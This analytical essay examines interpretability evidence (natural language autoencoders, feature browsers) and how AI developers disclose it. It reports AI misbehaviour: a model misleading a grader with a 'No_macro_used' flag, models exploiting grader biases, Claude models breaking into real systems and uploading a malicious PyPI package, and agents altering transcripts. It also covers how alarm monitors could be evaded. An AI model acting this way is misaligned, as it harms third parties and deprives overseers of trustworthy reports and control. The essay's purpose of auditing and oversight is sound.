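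| The text mentions the Bay Bridge | No | 66% |
| The text is a letter from 1962 | No | 70% |

Training doesn't penalize the claim about the letter, because the claim doesn't make the reconstruction worse, and it rewards the false claim about the Bay Bridge, which points the reconstructor towards roughly the right activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this pattern when they deleted claims from explanations of Claude Opus 4.6. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction the most, and removing false but related claims harmed it more than removing unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

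The NLAs made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore sensibly read explanations for their repeated themes, but they could test this rule only on claims about the input, which they could check against the text, so applying it to claims about what a model believes is an extrapolation.

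Because the verbalizer is also a capable language model, it might draw a conclusion that the model under study never drew from the same activation. The researchers consider this the most worrying possibility. An SAE or a linear probe is much less able to do this.

### Tests on Claude Opus 4.6

The researchers tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores improved with training, though some gains were small. On one classification task, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83 to 86 percent. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French only slightly reduced the variance explained, so the two copies had probably not developed a private code.

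The case studies are closer to what appears in a system card, and several come from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In the most convincing one, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the NLA's explanations described the user as really a Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers examined five such transcripts, each involving a different language, and found early references to the right language and almost none to other foreign languages. They suspected that in some training examples the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is a strong check because the training data exist independently of the NLA. But all five transcripts showed the fault, so they can't be used to estimate how often an NLA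 suggests a foreign language when the model goes on to answer in English.

In a second case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. Readers would have gotten a very different impression if a developer had reported only the references to deception.

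Editing an explanation can also change what the model does. When Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time. In another test, the prompt asked for an odd number while a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation brought back odd answers more effectively than steering in a random direction. But the original behaviour was brittle and didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API, so customers can't confirm even the behaviour, which can be tested without access to activations.

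Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did the most thorough examination of the claim that "the model believed it was being tested". They took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and counted the transcript as aware if a grader model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 explanations. Two of the researchers agreed with the grader on 97 percent of 186 explanations. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

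On ordinary work, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA had apparently picked up the subject rather than a belief about it. With only 50 transcripts, the 95 percent interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1 to 13 percent, and the 5 percent line may be too low. The any-of-50 rule also turns a small error rate per explanation into a much larger one per transcript. If each explanation independently had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, the rule would flag 5 percent of the transcripts it should not flag, and at 1 percent it would flag 39 percent.

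The researchers then changed how likely the model was to suspect a test. When they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every one, though several differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards or away from thinking about tests moved the measure as expected in six evaluations. But in a blackmail scenario, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly expressed. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. Anthropic's plain-language account has a bolder heading, "Understanding what Claude thinks but doesn't say".

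A negative result depends on which layer was read. In another experiment, auditing agents investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the model that graded it. With an NLA that read a layer just before the midpoint, the agents could find the root cause without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. NLAs at two-thirds depth mentioned specific biases but not the underlying idea of exploiting the grader, so a developer who had read only that layer could have reported that the idea was absent.

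Outsiders can study these faults on open models. Anthropic released its training code and trained NLAs, and Neuronpedia hosts an interface to them. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. The main NLA training for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 high-end graphics processors. Anyone with the hardware can run the released NLAs on thousands of ordinary conversations and count the false alarms, though the resulting rate might not hold for Claude.

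### Two hundred striking cases from harmless episodes

Suppose a developer has a tool that turns a model's activations into a verdict, and it wrongly reports hidden deception in 2 percent of harmless episodes. On 10,000 harmless episodes, it would produce about 200 false reports of deception. Each could come with a real transcript and an alarming paragraph about the model's thoughts.

Now add ten episodes in which the model really was deceptive, and suppose the reader catches eight of them:

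$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{8}{8 + 0.02 \times 10{,}000} = \frac{8}{208} \approx 3.8\%$$

If the developer published five flagged cases at random, there would be an 82 percent chance that all five were false. Choosing the five most vivid might not help, since a false explanation can be as vivid as a true one.

A second tool helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. Suppose it also catches 80 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones, independently of the first. Both tools would then flag about six real cases and four harmless ones, so most of the shared flags would be correct. But both tools use the same activations, and both may flag a conversation that only discusses deception. If the second tool repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 100 would remain, and only about 6 percent of the shared flags would be correct.

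When a developer discovers an episode through the model's conduct, for example because the model broke into a company's database, the developer doesn't need an NLA to establish that something went wrong. The false-alarm rate still matters for the account of what the model was thinking, because the developer may apply the NLA to thousands of tokens in the transcript and quote its output for only a handful.

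### An example from the Claude Mythos Preview system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, draws on several kinds of internal evidence. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, lists directions for emotions, an activation verbalizer, and SAE features with names such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These labels are interpretations, as is the name of any latent.

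Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reprint one of the card's examples. Anthropic had told the model to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. According to the NLA, the model was reasoning about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead the grader. The transcript alone shows that the model used a macro, so the NLA is needed only as evidence of the motive.

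The paper shows only this training transcript. It doesn't state how many transcripts the auditors examined, how they picked this one, or the false-alarm rate, meaning how often the NLA mentions misleading a grader when a model has followed its instructions. The 2-in-50 rate for Claude Code can't substitute for that rate, because it comes from a different model and a different kind of claim. The example therefore supports only the claim that the NLA produced such a reading at least once.

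### The September 2026 incident assessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must retrieve a secret from a practice target. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated.

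In July, Anthropic reported that Claude apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Six weeks later, in September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims based "solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic describes its search unusually well. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but this scan missed some transcripts with internet access, including the one containing the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, which flagged 9.2 million (1.9 percent), and Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The four incidents comprised seven runs. Anthropic analysed three of the incidents in depth and published the Mythos 5 transcript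 in full. For the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, it analysed the most aggressive of four runs.

So the examples are not a hand-picked gallery of incidents. The internal evidence is harder to judge. Anthropic used NLAs and a tool called the template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It reports these rates for Mythos 5 and for an unreleased research model involved in another incident:

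| Signal | How often it appeared | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 writes that its environment is simulated; T-lens picks up words of doubt | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
| Mythos 5 writes that its environment is simulated; NLA text suggests it is real | 44 of 234 actions | None given |
| Mythos 5 answers that its actions are harmless; NLA text suggests rationalization | 103 of 2,430 answers | None given |
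| Research model says it would stop if the target were real, then carries on; NLA text suggests rationalization | 10 of 210 answers | No reliable signal in answers where it stopped |

For the 44 actions, Anthropic excluded cases where the surrounding text questioned whether the environment was real, which removes one obvious source of false alarms. The NLA's verbalizer is another possible source. It starts as a copy of a Claude model, so it might conclude from an activation that the environment was real even if the original model had not. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged 79 percent of the incident's tool outputs to come from real systems when Anthropic showed them each output on its own. In one published example, the NLA text describes "a real Stripe Checkout page", where "real" might mean only that the payment page worked. Repeating the exercise in a genuine simulation would give a useful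 comparison. If the NLA text suggested "this is real" in 19 percent of actions there too, the 44 actions would not be evidence of hidden doubt.

The 103 answers are weaker evidence. They make up 4.2 percent of the total, and a reader with a 4 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 97 of 2,430 harmless answers. Anthropic tried to exclude chance readings by requiring the signal in at least ten tokens and in at least three of five repeated NLA samples. Repetition reduces random errors but won't catch a consistent misreading of an argument. The signal may also be benign. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the text.

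The comparison for the research model doesn't settle this either. Answers in which the model stopped contain no argument for continuing, so an NLA that merely described the text would show no rationalization in them. Anthropic also doesn't state how many such answers it checked. If they were the 15 remaining from the same question (225 answers in which the model said it would stop, minus the 210 in which it carried on), a signal with the same underlying rate of 4.8 percent would have about a 48 percent chance of not appearing in any of them.

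Anthropic calls the internal results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and says they "weakly" suggest a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. That wording fits the evidence. The model's behaviour is stronger evidence of biased reasoning. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1 percent of actions, compared with 79 percent for copies that saw the outputs in isolation. When Anthropic reran a key moment with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but attacked about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live reliably stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

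Rerunning edited transcripts is also a more direct test of causes. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports negative results for interpretability tools like those it uses in system cards. An AI agent used the tools' outputs to judge claims that a feature of a prompt caused a behaviour. The outputs almost always contained descriptions of both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. The feature and the behaviour were usually visible in the transcript already. Anthropic cautions that the test is only a proxy, because anyone able to sample the model could find the answer by changing the prompt. That is a good reason to publish the reruns next to the NLA excerpts in an incident report.

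### Anthropic's change of priorities in December 2026

Evidence about single episodes is likely to become more common. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research.

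One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other reason is the growing number of incidents. Lindsey points out that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

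The change makes sense for safety, but it leaves readers more dependent on the developer's record-keeping. A developer can publish a random sample from a fixed dictionary, whereas a monitor produces a stream of alarms, and the developer decides which to investigate, dismiss or describe in public. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to cover every token in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Somebody therefore has to choose which passages to explain, and readers need to know whether that choice was made before or after anyone saw the explanations.

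Anthropic has started to publish more reports between model releases. One of them, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), groups its cases into four kinds of behaviour but leaves out some detail to protect the organisations affected. Outside review can make up for such gaps only if the reviewers see more than the public does. The evaluation group METR based its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) solely on Anthropic's internal report, under terms that let Anthropic redact or veto the review, though Anthropic did neither.

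Even investigators on site may have no evidence from inside the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and couldn't query the main model involved. METR found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them.

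For the Claude incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide-ranging access for at least eight weeks, including to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. If METR can also run the NLAs, it could apply them to a random sample of those transcripts and publish the missing false-alarm rates.

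## Using public feature browsers as partial disclosure

Few outsiders will get the access that METR has, but anyone can look at some of the underlying data for two closed models. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a feature browser, a website where a latent has its own page of texts that activate it. Readers can use these browsers to check latents that the developer's paper doesn't discuss.

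### What the two browsers show

Anthropic's browser is part of the web version of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. Templeton and colleagues link each feature they discuss to a page showing the texts that activate it most strongly, plus random samples from evenly spaced bands between zero and the maximum activation. An interactive map places features with similar directions close together. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature are features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, then Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, and further out are features for tourist attractions as distant as the Isle of Skye. The map includes neighbourhoods that the paper doesn't cover, but the team doesn't state how many features have pages or describe a way to pick one at random.

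OpenAI's viewer for GPT-4 has an "I'm feeling lucky" button that opens a random latent, but according to a notice on the site, only 65,536 of the 16 million latents (about 0.4 percent) are available. The notice doesn't explain how OpenAI chose them. If they are an arbitrary block, they are as good as a random sample, but if OpenAI picked them for readability, they are only a very large set of selected examples. The programmer Simon Willison, who tried the viewer on the day of its release, found a latent that seemed to mix three subjects: approval from God, patients telling their doctors which medicines they take, and reports to the Admiralty. This is a small sign that OpenAI didn't filter strictly.

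| | Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | OpenAI, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the largest dictionary | 34 million | 16 million |
| Latents with a page | Not stated | 65,536 |
| Random draw | None described | Yes, by button |
| Source of the texts | The Pile without one collection of books, and Common Crawl | The Pile without its copyrighted parts |
| Activation range | Strongest texts, plus samples from evenly spaced bands | Not stated in the announcement |

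OpenAI and Anthropic both show public text instead of their own training data. OpenAI's version of The Pile leaves out two subtitle collections, among other things. Many of Anthropic's examples read like film dialogue, so a GPT-4 latent for quarrels or confessions might have poor examples only because the subtitles are missing.

Anthropic's evenly spaced bands are better than a list of top texts, but they can mislead a reader who just counts how many texts fit the name. Most activations are weak, and the page gives weak and strong bands similar space. This invented latent has four bands:

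| Band | Share of all activations | Texts that fit the name |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 90% | 20% |
| Second | 7% | 60% |
| Third | 2% | 90% |
| Strongest | 1% | 100% |

With equal samples from each band, about 68 percent of the displayed texts fit the latent's name, compared with only 25 percent across all its activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, by an outside researcher, suggests adding one number next to each band's texts, the band's share of activations, so that readers could calculate the 25 percent themselves.

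Both browsers are more than two years old. The May 2026 version of the Sonnet paper still tells readers to click on a feature's number, and in June 2026 OpenAI's announcement still linked to its viewer. Some pages behind these links may not load, so an auditor should first check that they do and save a copy of each.

### An audit of fifty latents

An outsider can use a feature browser to estimate what share of its latents are readable. OpenAI's viewer suits this audit better because the number of available latents is known. The audit has five steps.

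1. Fix the draw before opening any page. The auditor numbers the 65,536 latents and announces a rule for picking 50, such as feeding the result of a future public lottery into a random-number generator. The random button is easier, but readers can't tell how often somebody pressed it.
2. Save each page and split its texts in half by a fixed rule. If the page has activation bands, taking alternate texts within each band puts strong and weak activations in both halves.
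3. Have one person write a description from the first half, or record that there is no pattern.
4. Mix ten texts from the second half with ten from the pages of other latents in the draw. A second person, who has only the description, decides which texts belong to the latent. The description passes if at least 17 of the 20 answers are right, which coin flips would achieve about 0.1 percent of the time.
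5. Publish the result for all 50.

The other latents' texts are necessary because every text on a latent's page activates it. Without them, "sentences in English" would be a perfect description of almost any latent. The unused texts guard against descriptions that fit only the texts used to write them. A reader of Willison's example might propose "reporting to a higher authority", which roughly fits God, the doctor and the Admiralty. The unused texts should also fit if the latent responds to that, but they probably won't if the reader has only found a way to connect three unrelated subjects.

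Suppose the audit of 50 latents has these invented results:

| Outcome | Latents |
|---|---|
| Description passed | 31 |
| Description failed | 8 |
| No pattern found | 9 |
| Page missing, or too few texts | 2 |

The readable share is 62 percent. The formula used earlier for sampled latents gives an interval of 48 to 74 percent, or roughly 32,000 to 49,000 of the latents in the viewer. Leaving out the two missing pages would raise the share to 65 percent, so the auditor should report both figures. The result applies to all 16 million latents only if OpenAI chose the 65,536 in the viewer at random, which OpenAI could confirm or deny in one sentence.

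This test is fairly easy because texts from unrelated latents are easy to rule out. Anthropic's map could supply harder texts. For the bridge feature, an auditor could mix in texts from the Alcatraz page, which would expose a description as vague as "San Francisco landmarks". But the bridge feature also responds weakly to other landmarks in the city, and the Alcatraz page doesn't show how strongly the bridge feature responded to those texts, so the auditor would mark some correct answers wrong.

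Anthropic's pages can't support an estimate for the whole dictionary, because the team chose which features to link, but they are well suited to checking the published labels. The appendix of safety-relevant features gives a short description of each, mostly written by Claude, so an auditor can skip the third step and test those descriptions on the random samples. The auditor can also grade the texts in each band on the 0-to-3 rubric that Templeton and colleagues used.

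### What the pages leave open

A latent that passes the audit may still have no effect on the model's output, and checking for an effect requires a steering test, not just example texts. Example texts also can't measure sensitivity, because a page for a deception latent doesn't show the lies that failed to activate it. They also don't show how much of the model's activity the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

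Features missing from a published list have already caused one dispute. The researcher who suggested printing the shares also compared Anthropic's lists of safety-relevant features from its smallest and largest dictionaries. Only 7 of the 22 features listed for the smallest had a related feature in the list for the largest, which the researcher took as evidence that SAEs don't consistently find the same features. A commenter replied that the lists were probably not exhaustive, and was 80 percent confident of finding counterparts for at least some of the other 15 with fuller access to Anthropic's map. The researcher agreed this was plausible. Neither could settle the question without Anthropic's help, because a feature missing from the list may still be in the dictionary.

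Templeton and colleagues also left one feature unlinked because its texts were unpleasant, though the appendix links to other features with hateful content. The unlinked feature responds to text about drugs, violence and abuse, and the team estimated that it contributed more than any other feature to Sonnet's refusal to explain how to make methamphetamine. Even if there were good reasons to withhold the texts, outsiders can't check the label of a feature that seems to matter for safety.

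Filtering within a page is harder to notice. Suppose 60 percent of a latent's activating texts fit its name, and a developer removes three-quarters of the rest before display, perhaps as spam or offensive material. The share of displayed texts that fit the name rises to 86 percent. Without the model, an outsider can't find out which texts should have been on the page. There is no sign that either company did this to make its latents' names look more accurate, but an audit of the pages would not detect it.

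### What users of open models can do

With an open model, users can test their own text. Neuronpedia lets them see which latents the text activates most, steer the model, jump to a random latent, and search more than 50 million latents and other directions. A user who doubts that a bridge latent responds to indirect mentions can run a small sensitivity test in a few minutes by writing twenty such mentions and counting how many activate it.

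The contrast is clearest within OpenAI's own work. Neuronpedia's *4-MLP_128K-OAI* page covers one of the company's GPT-2 dictionaries, lists all 131,072 of its latents and names the repository that holds the files. For GPT-4, OpenAI released only the feature pages. Open browsers have gaps too. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small*, which hosts an older OpenAI set from December 2023, has a random button but doesn't let users test their own text. Users can instead run GPT-2 themselves, and the free library described in the *sae-vis announcement post* produces dashboards like Anthropic's and a view listing the top features for any prompt.

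Goodfire's neuron atlas, released in November 2026, covers the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and comes with stronger tests of its descriptions. Tigges and colleagues gave a judge model the description of a neuron, and it predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. They also used descriptions to write new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This second result is impressive because a description that merely summarised a few displayed passages would be unlikely to produce it. The 95 percent figure comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easier test than a comparison with near misses. Accuracy might be lower on near misses, and anyone can check this by downloading the model.

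### What a closed-model developer could add

Most of these functions don't require releasing the weights, because the developer can run the model on its own servers and return only the results. Anthropic had already built much of what it would need. The contributions list at the end of the Sonnet paper includes feature displays that worked for millions of features, a server that ran the SAE, an interface that showed which features were active on a prompt, and another for steering. Researchers used these tools inside the company, so Anthropic would still need to make them safe and affordable for public use.

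| Function | What it would let outsiders check |
|---|---|
| Random draw from every latent, dead ones included | The live and readable shares |
| Each band's share of activations | How often the name fits in ordinary text |
| Activity of a chosen latent on the user's text | Sensitivity |
| Reconstruction error on the user's text | Subjects the dictionary covers badly |
| Steering at a few fixed strengths | Causal effect, including failures |

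The first two rows need only data the developer already has, and they reveal almost nothing about the model. The third would help most, because a developer can tidy up a fixed set of pages in advance but would find it much harder to fake sensible results for text it hasn't seen. A user with unlimited queries could learn a good deal about the model's activations, but limiting the number of queries and rounding the results would reduce that risk. Steering has a precedent in Golden Gate Claude, a version of Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, which Anthropic briefly opened to the public in 2024, though users couldn't choose the feature.

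Releasing the dictionary itself would disclose more than a feature browser does. Each latent's direction has as many numbers as the model's activation vector, so even one direction would reveal the width of a model whose size Anthropic keeps secret. Outsiders still couldn't use the dictionary to compute any activations without the model's weights.

### A concession, or borrowed credibility?

Critics have used public browsers, which is the best argument that the browsers are a real concession. Willison's muddled latent came from OpenAI's viewer, and the dispute over the 22 features started from lists that Anthropic published. A company that cared only about appearances would have printed just five good examples per feature. Including a random button is especially generous because the company gives up control over what a visitor sees first.

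The case against feature browsers is that they can look like verification while letting outsiders check very little. Visitors who find most of the pages sensible may come away trusting the paper's larger claims about steering or safety, which the pages don't test. The developer ran the model, chose the latents and selected the texts, and it doesn't have to explain a failed audit or keep the site online. On this view, the company gains some of the credibility of open research without being accountable to anyone.

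Both arguments are right, but about different claims. The pages are useful evidence for claims that readable latents exist or that a particular label is accurate, and the developer could easily have withheld them. A browser should count for little as evidence about the whole dictionary until the developer states how it chose the latents. OpenAI's viewer comes closer to this because it gives a count and allows a random draw, while Anthropic's pages give more detail on each latent they include.

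## What developers may fairly withhold

A developer that leaves most of its latents out of a public browser may have a good reason. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues cite safety and competition to explain omissions "such as" the model's size and the units on certain plots. They deserve credit for admitting the omissions, but they don't say which reason applies to each one, and "such as" leaves the list open. The paper gives no downstream loss, for example, and readers can't tell whether Anthropic considers it a secret, never measured it or thought it not worth reporting.

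Safety and competition are fair reasons to withhold some items but not others, so each item needs to be judged separately. The first question is whether publishing it would cause the harm the developer fears. If it would, the second question is whether the developer could publish something less revealing that still lets readers check the claim.

### What outsiders lose when a model is closed

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett et al., 2026) sets out which scientific conclusions researchers can draw from closed and open models. A closed model is enough for an existence proof, such as showing that some system can do a task. Evaluating a closed model or comparing it with others works only in principle. For mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internals, the paper's answer is "no" for closed models. The answer for open-weight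 models is only "sometimes", because some questions also require the training data or training code.

In this argument, a closed model is a system that takes in text and returns text, which is all that customers see. The argument is about why only Anthropic's own researchers can establish or check their findings about Sonnet, and it includes three obstacles that a developer's paper can partly remove. It doesn't suggest that the findings are wrong, because those researchers have Sonnet's weights and activations.

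Developers change models without renaming them. Between March and June 2023, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by up to 60 percent. Templeton and colleagues handle this well by naming the version and its release date, 4 March 2024, and stating that they studied the exact model then in production. Developers lose nothing by disclosing this, but once they retire a model, outsiders can't repeat even the experiments that need only its replies.

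A commercial product surrounds the model with hidden instructions, filters and other components, so a customer who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model or a filter produced it. A developer who claims that a feature inside the model caused a refusal therefore has to state which of these components were running.

The last is information restriction. Customers don't get the activations, and they seldom get full token probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since the original GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that lets users look up the probability of any token they choose.

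Their "no" applies to closed models as companies now offer them. They mention the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US service that lets researchers study the internal states of open models on shared computers. A developer could offer a similar service for a closed model.

### Five grounds for withholding

The usual commercial argument for secrecy is that competitors could use a model's size, training recipe or compute budget to catch up. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) again lists compute and training information as commercially sensitive. Trade secrecy isn't always selfish, since speeding up competitors may leave everyone less time for safety work. But the developer profits from the secrecy and decides what counts as a secret, so it could also claim trade secrecy to hide an embarrassing failure rate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*,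 adds that competing companies find it hard, socially and legally, to share details in private. They learn about each other's work mainly from papers and system cards, which often lack the detail needed to copy a safety method. Some details are therefore worth publishing because they help competitors. Developers may fairly treat the weights, the model's dimensions, its training text and its compute as trade secrets, but not how well a dictionary works or how many experiments failed.

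Security is the best argument for keeping the weights private. A developer can't recall stolen weights, and whoever holds them can run the model without the developer's filters. Every outside copy also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026, and that in May attackers probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. The key was for public models and METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information, so the incidents show that attackers target evaluators but not that sharing leads to leaks. The main objection to the security argument is that it justifies withholding only the weights, and perhaps very large sets of activations that could help someone train a copy. It doesn't justify withholding the fact that 65 percent of a dictionary's latents are dead, for example, because a thief gains nothing from knowing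 it.

Some features contribute to a model's refusals, and someone who can edit activations might use them to weaken its safeguards. A developer can reasonably keep the directions of these features private, along with any texts that show how to influence them. But customers of a closed model can't edit its activations, so a direction is of little use to them unless the weights leak or the finding carries over to an open model, where anyone can already search for such features. This risk therefore justifies withholding only the details of a few features, and the developer can still publish how many it withheld and how they scored.

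The texts that activate a latent may include a private person's details or pages from a novel. Privacy and copyright justify removing those passages, but removing them can make the latent's name look more accurate than it is. On the invented feature page, the share of texts that fitted the name rose from 60 to 86 percent. The developer can prevent this by replacing each removed passage with a marker that gives the passage's activation strength, the reason for removal and whether the passage fitted the name. Readers could then still see that 60 percent of the texts fitted. The developer can also show public text instead, except for latents that respond mainly to private material such as customer chats.

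The hardest case is a feature or probe that the developer uses as an alarm. Attackers who know exactly what triggers it can word their requests to avoid it, and later models may learn about it from their training data. But outsiders have little reason to trust a monitor that only its owner has tested. The developer can withhold the trigger, the threshold and the examples the monitor missed, but publish its error rates on a described set of tests. Even publishing the error rates is open to dispute, because a very low detection rate would encourage attacks. In that case, the developer could give the rate to an outside reviewer at once and publish it after improving the monitor.

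### Testing the grounds on eight items

| Item | Best ground for withholding it | What the developer can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Security and trade secrets | Results of outsiders' tests, run on its own servers |
| Dictionary | Trade secrets, and misuse of a few features | A random sample of latents with texts and scores |
| Layer | Trade secrets, if its number reveals the model's depth | Its relative position, such as "halfway" |
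| Absolute loss | Trade secrets, though the case is weak | The increase in loss when the dictionary replaces the activations |
| Variance explained | None | The figure |
| Dead fraction | None | The figure, with the size of the text sample |
| Score distributions | None for the scores, privacy or misuse for some texts | Every score, with a marker for each missing text |
| Number of prompts tried | None | The count, even if some prompts are too sensitive to print |

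The lower half of the table contains most of what a reader needs to detect selective reporting. Templeton and colleagues' paper supports this division. They published the layer's relative position, the sizes of the three dictionaries, the fraction of dead features in each, and a lower bound for variance explained, without disclosing the model's size. Having released those figures, they could hardly argue that the number of prompts they tried would reveal more about Sonnet's design.

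Incident counts are similar. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins. A competitor could use that number to guess at how much testing and training the company does, but couldn't build anything with it.

### Numbers that reveal a model's size

Ratios are usually safe because the model's dimensions cancel out. Variance explained divides one squared length by another, and both grow with the number of values in an activation, $D$. The same result without the division can reveal $D$. Templeton and colleagues rescaled Sonnet's activations so that their average squared length equals $D$. Suppose a developer does the same and reports that a dictionary leaves 35 percent of the variance unexplained, with a raw squared error of 1,434. If the average activation is close to zero, a reader can calculate

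$$D \approx \frac{1{,}434}{0.35} \approx 4{,}100$$

Readers can also calculate $D$ from the compute spent on training the dictionary. Training an ordinary SAE with $F$ latents on $N$ tokens takes roughly $12 \times D \times F \times N$ arithmetic operations. If a plot showed $4.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations for a million latents and 10 billion tokens, readers would again get a $D$ of about 4,100.

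Once readers know $D$, they can estimate the model's size from the number of layers, because a conventional language model has about $12 \times \text{layers} \times D^2$ weights. With 32 layers, that comes to about 6.4 billion. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to leave the units off a plot of a dictionary's training loss or compute, and to write "halfway through the model" instead of "layer 16". Even a fraction can be a clue, because if OpenAI's "five-sixths of the way" through GPT-4 is exact, the number of layers is a multiple of six.

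Compute-equivalent loss is more contentious. OpenAI's figure of 10 percent for GPT-4 reveals neither the model's loss nor its compute, but the curve that readers need to check such a figure can give the secret away. In the invented case used earlier, the dictionary raises the loss by 0.2, the compute ratio is 6.7 and the exponent is 0.05. If the developer publishes all three, a reader can recover the model's loss:

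$$\ell_{\text{true}} = \frac{0.2}{6.7^{0.05} - 1} \approx 2.0$$

If the curve also shows compute in absolute units, the reader can find the point where the loss is 2.0 and read off how much compute the developer used. Plotting compute as a share of the model's budget would hide that amount but still reveal the loss.

A developer reveals fairly little by disclosing absolute loss alone. To estimate compute from it, a reader would need a curve relating loss to compute for another company's models, trained on different text. If that curve were off by 5 percent, the compute estimate would be off by a factor of $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.7. OpenAI sold access to the original GPT-3 even though outsiders who could get the probability of any token could calculate the model's loss on any text. Still, a developer who keeps absolute loss private does readers little harm, since they can answer most of their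 questions from the increase in loss.

Several harmless numbers may together disclose something harmful, as in the calculation above. A developer who withholds numbers for this reason should be able to show such a calculation, if necessary to an auditor in private. Knowing that a developer tried 80 prompts, for example, does not let anyone calculate its model's size.

### When withheld examples change a judgement

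Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which contained more than the public one. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would have rated the monitoring too highly and had no way to tell.

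Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a list of what a monitor missed could help someone get past it. That reason doesn't justify withholding a warning that the missing examples make the monitoring look worse. The public learned this only because METR reported it and Anthropic left the passage in.

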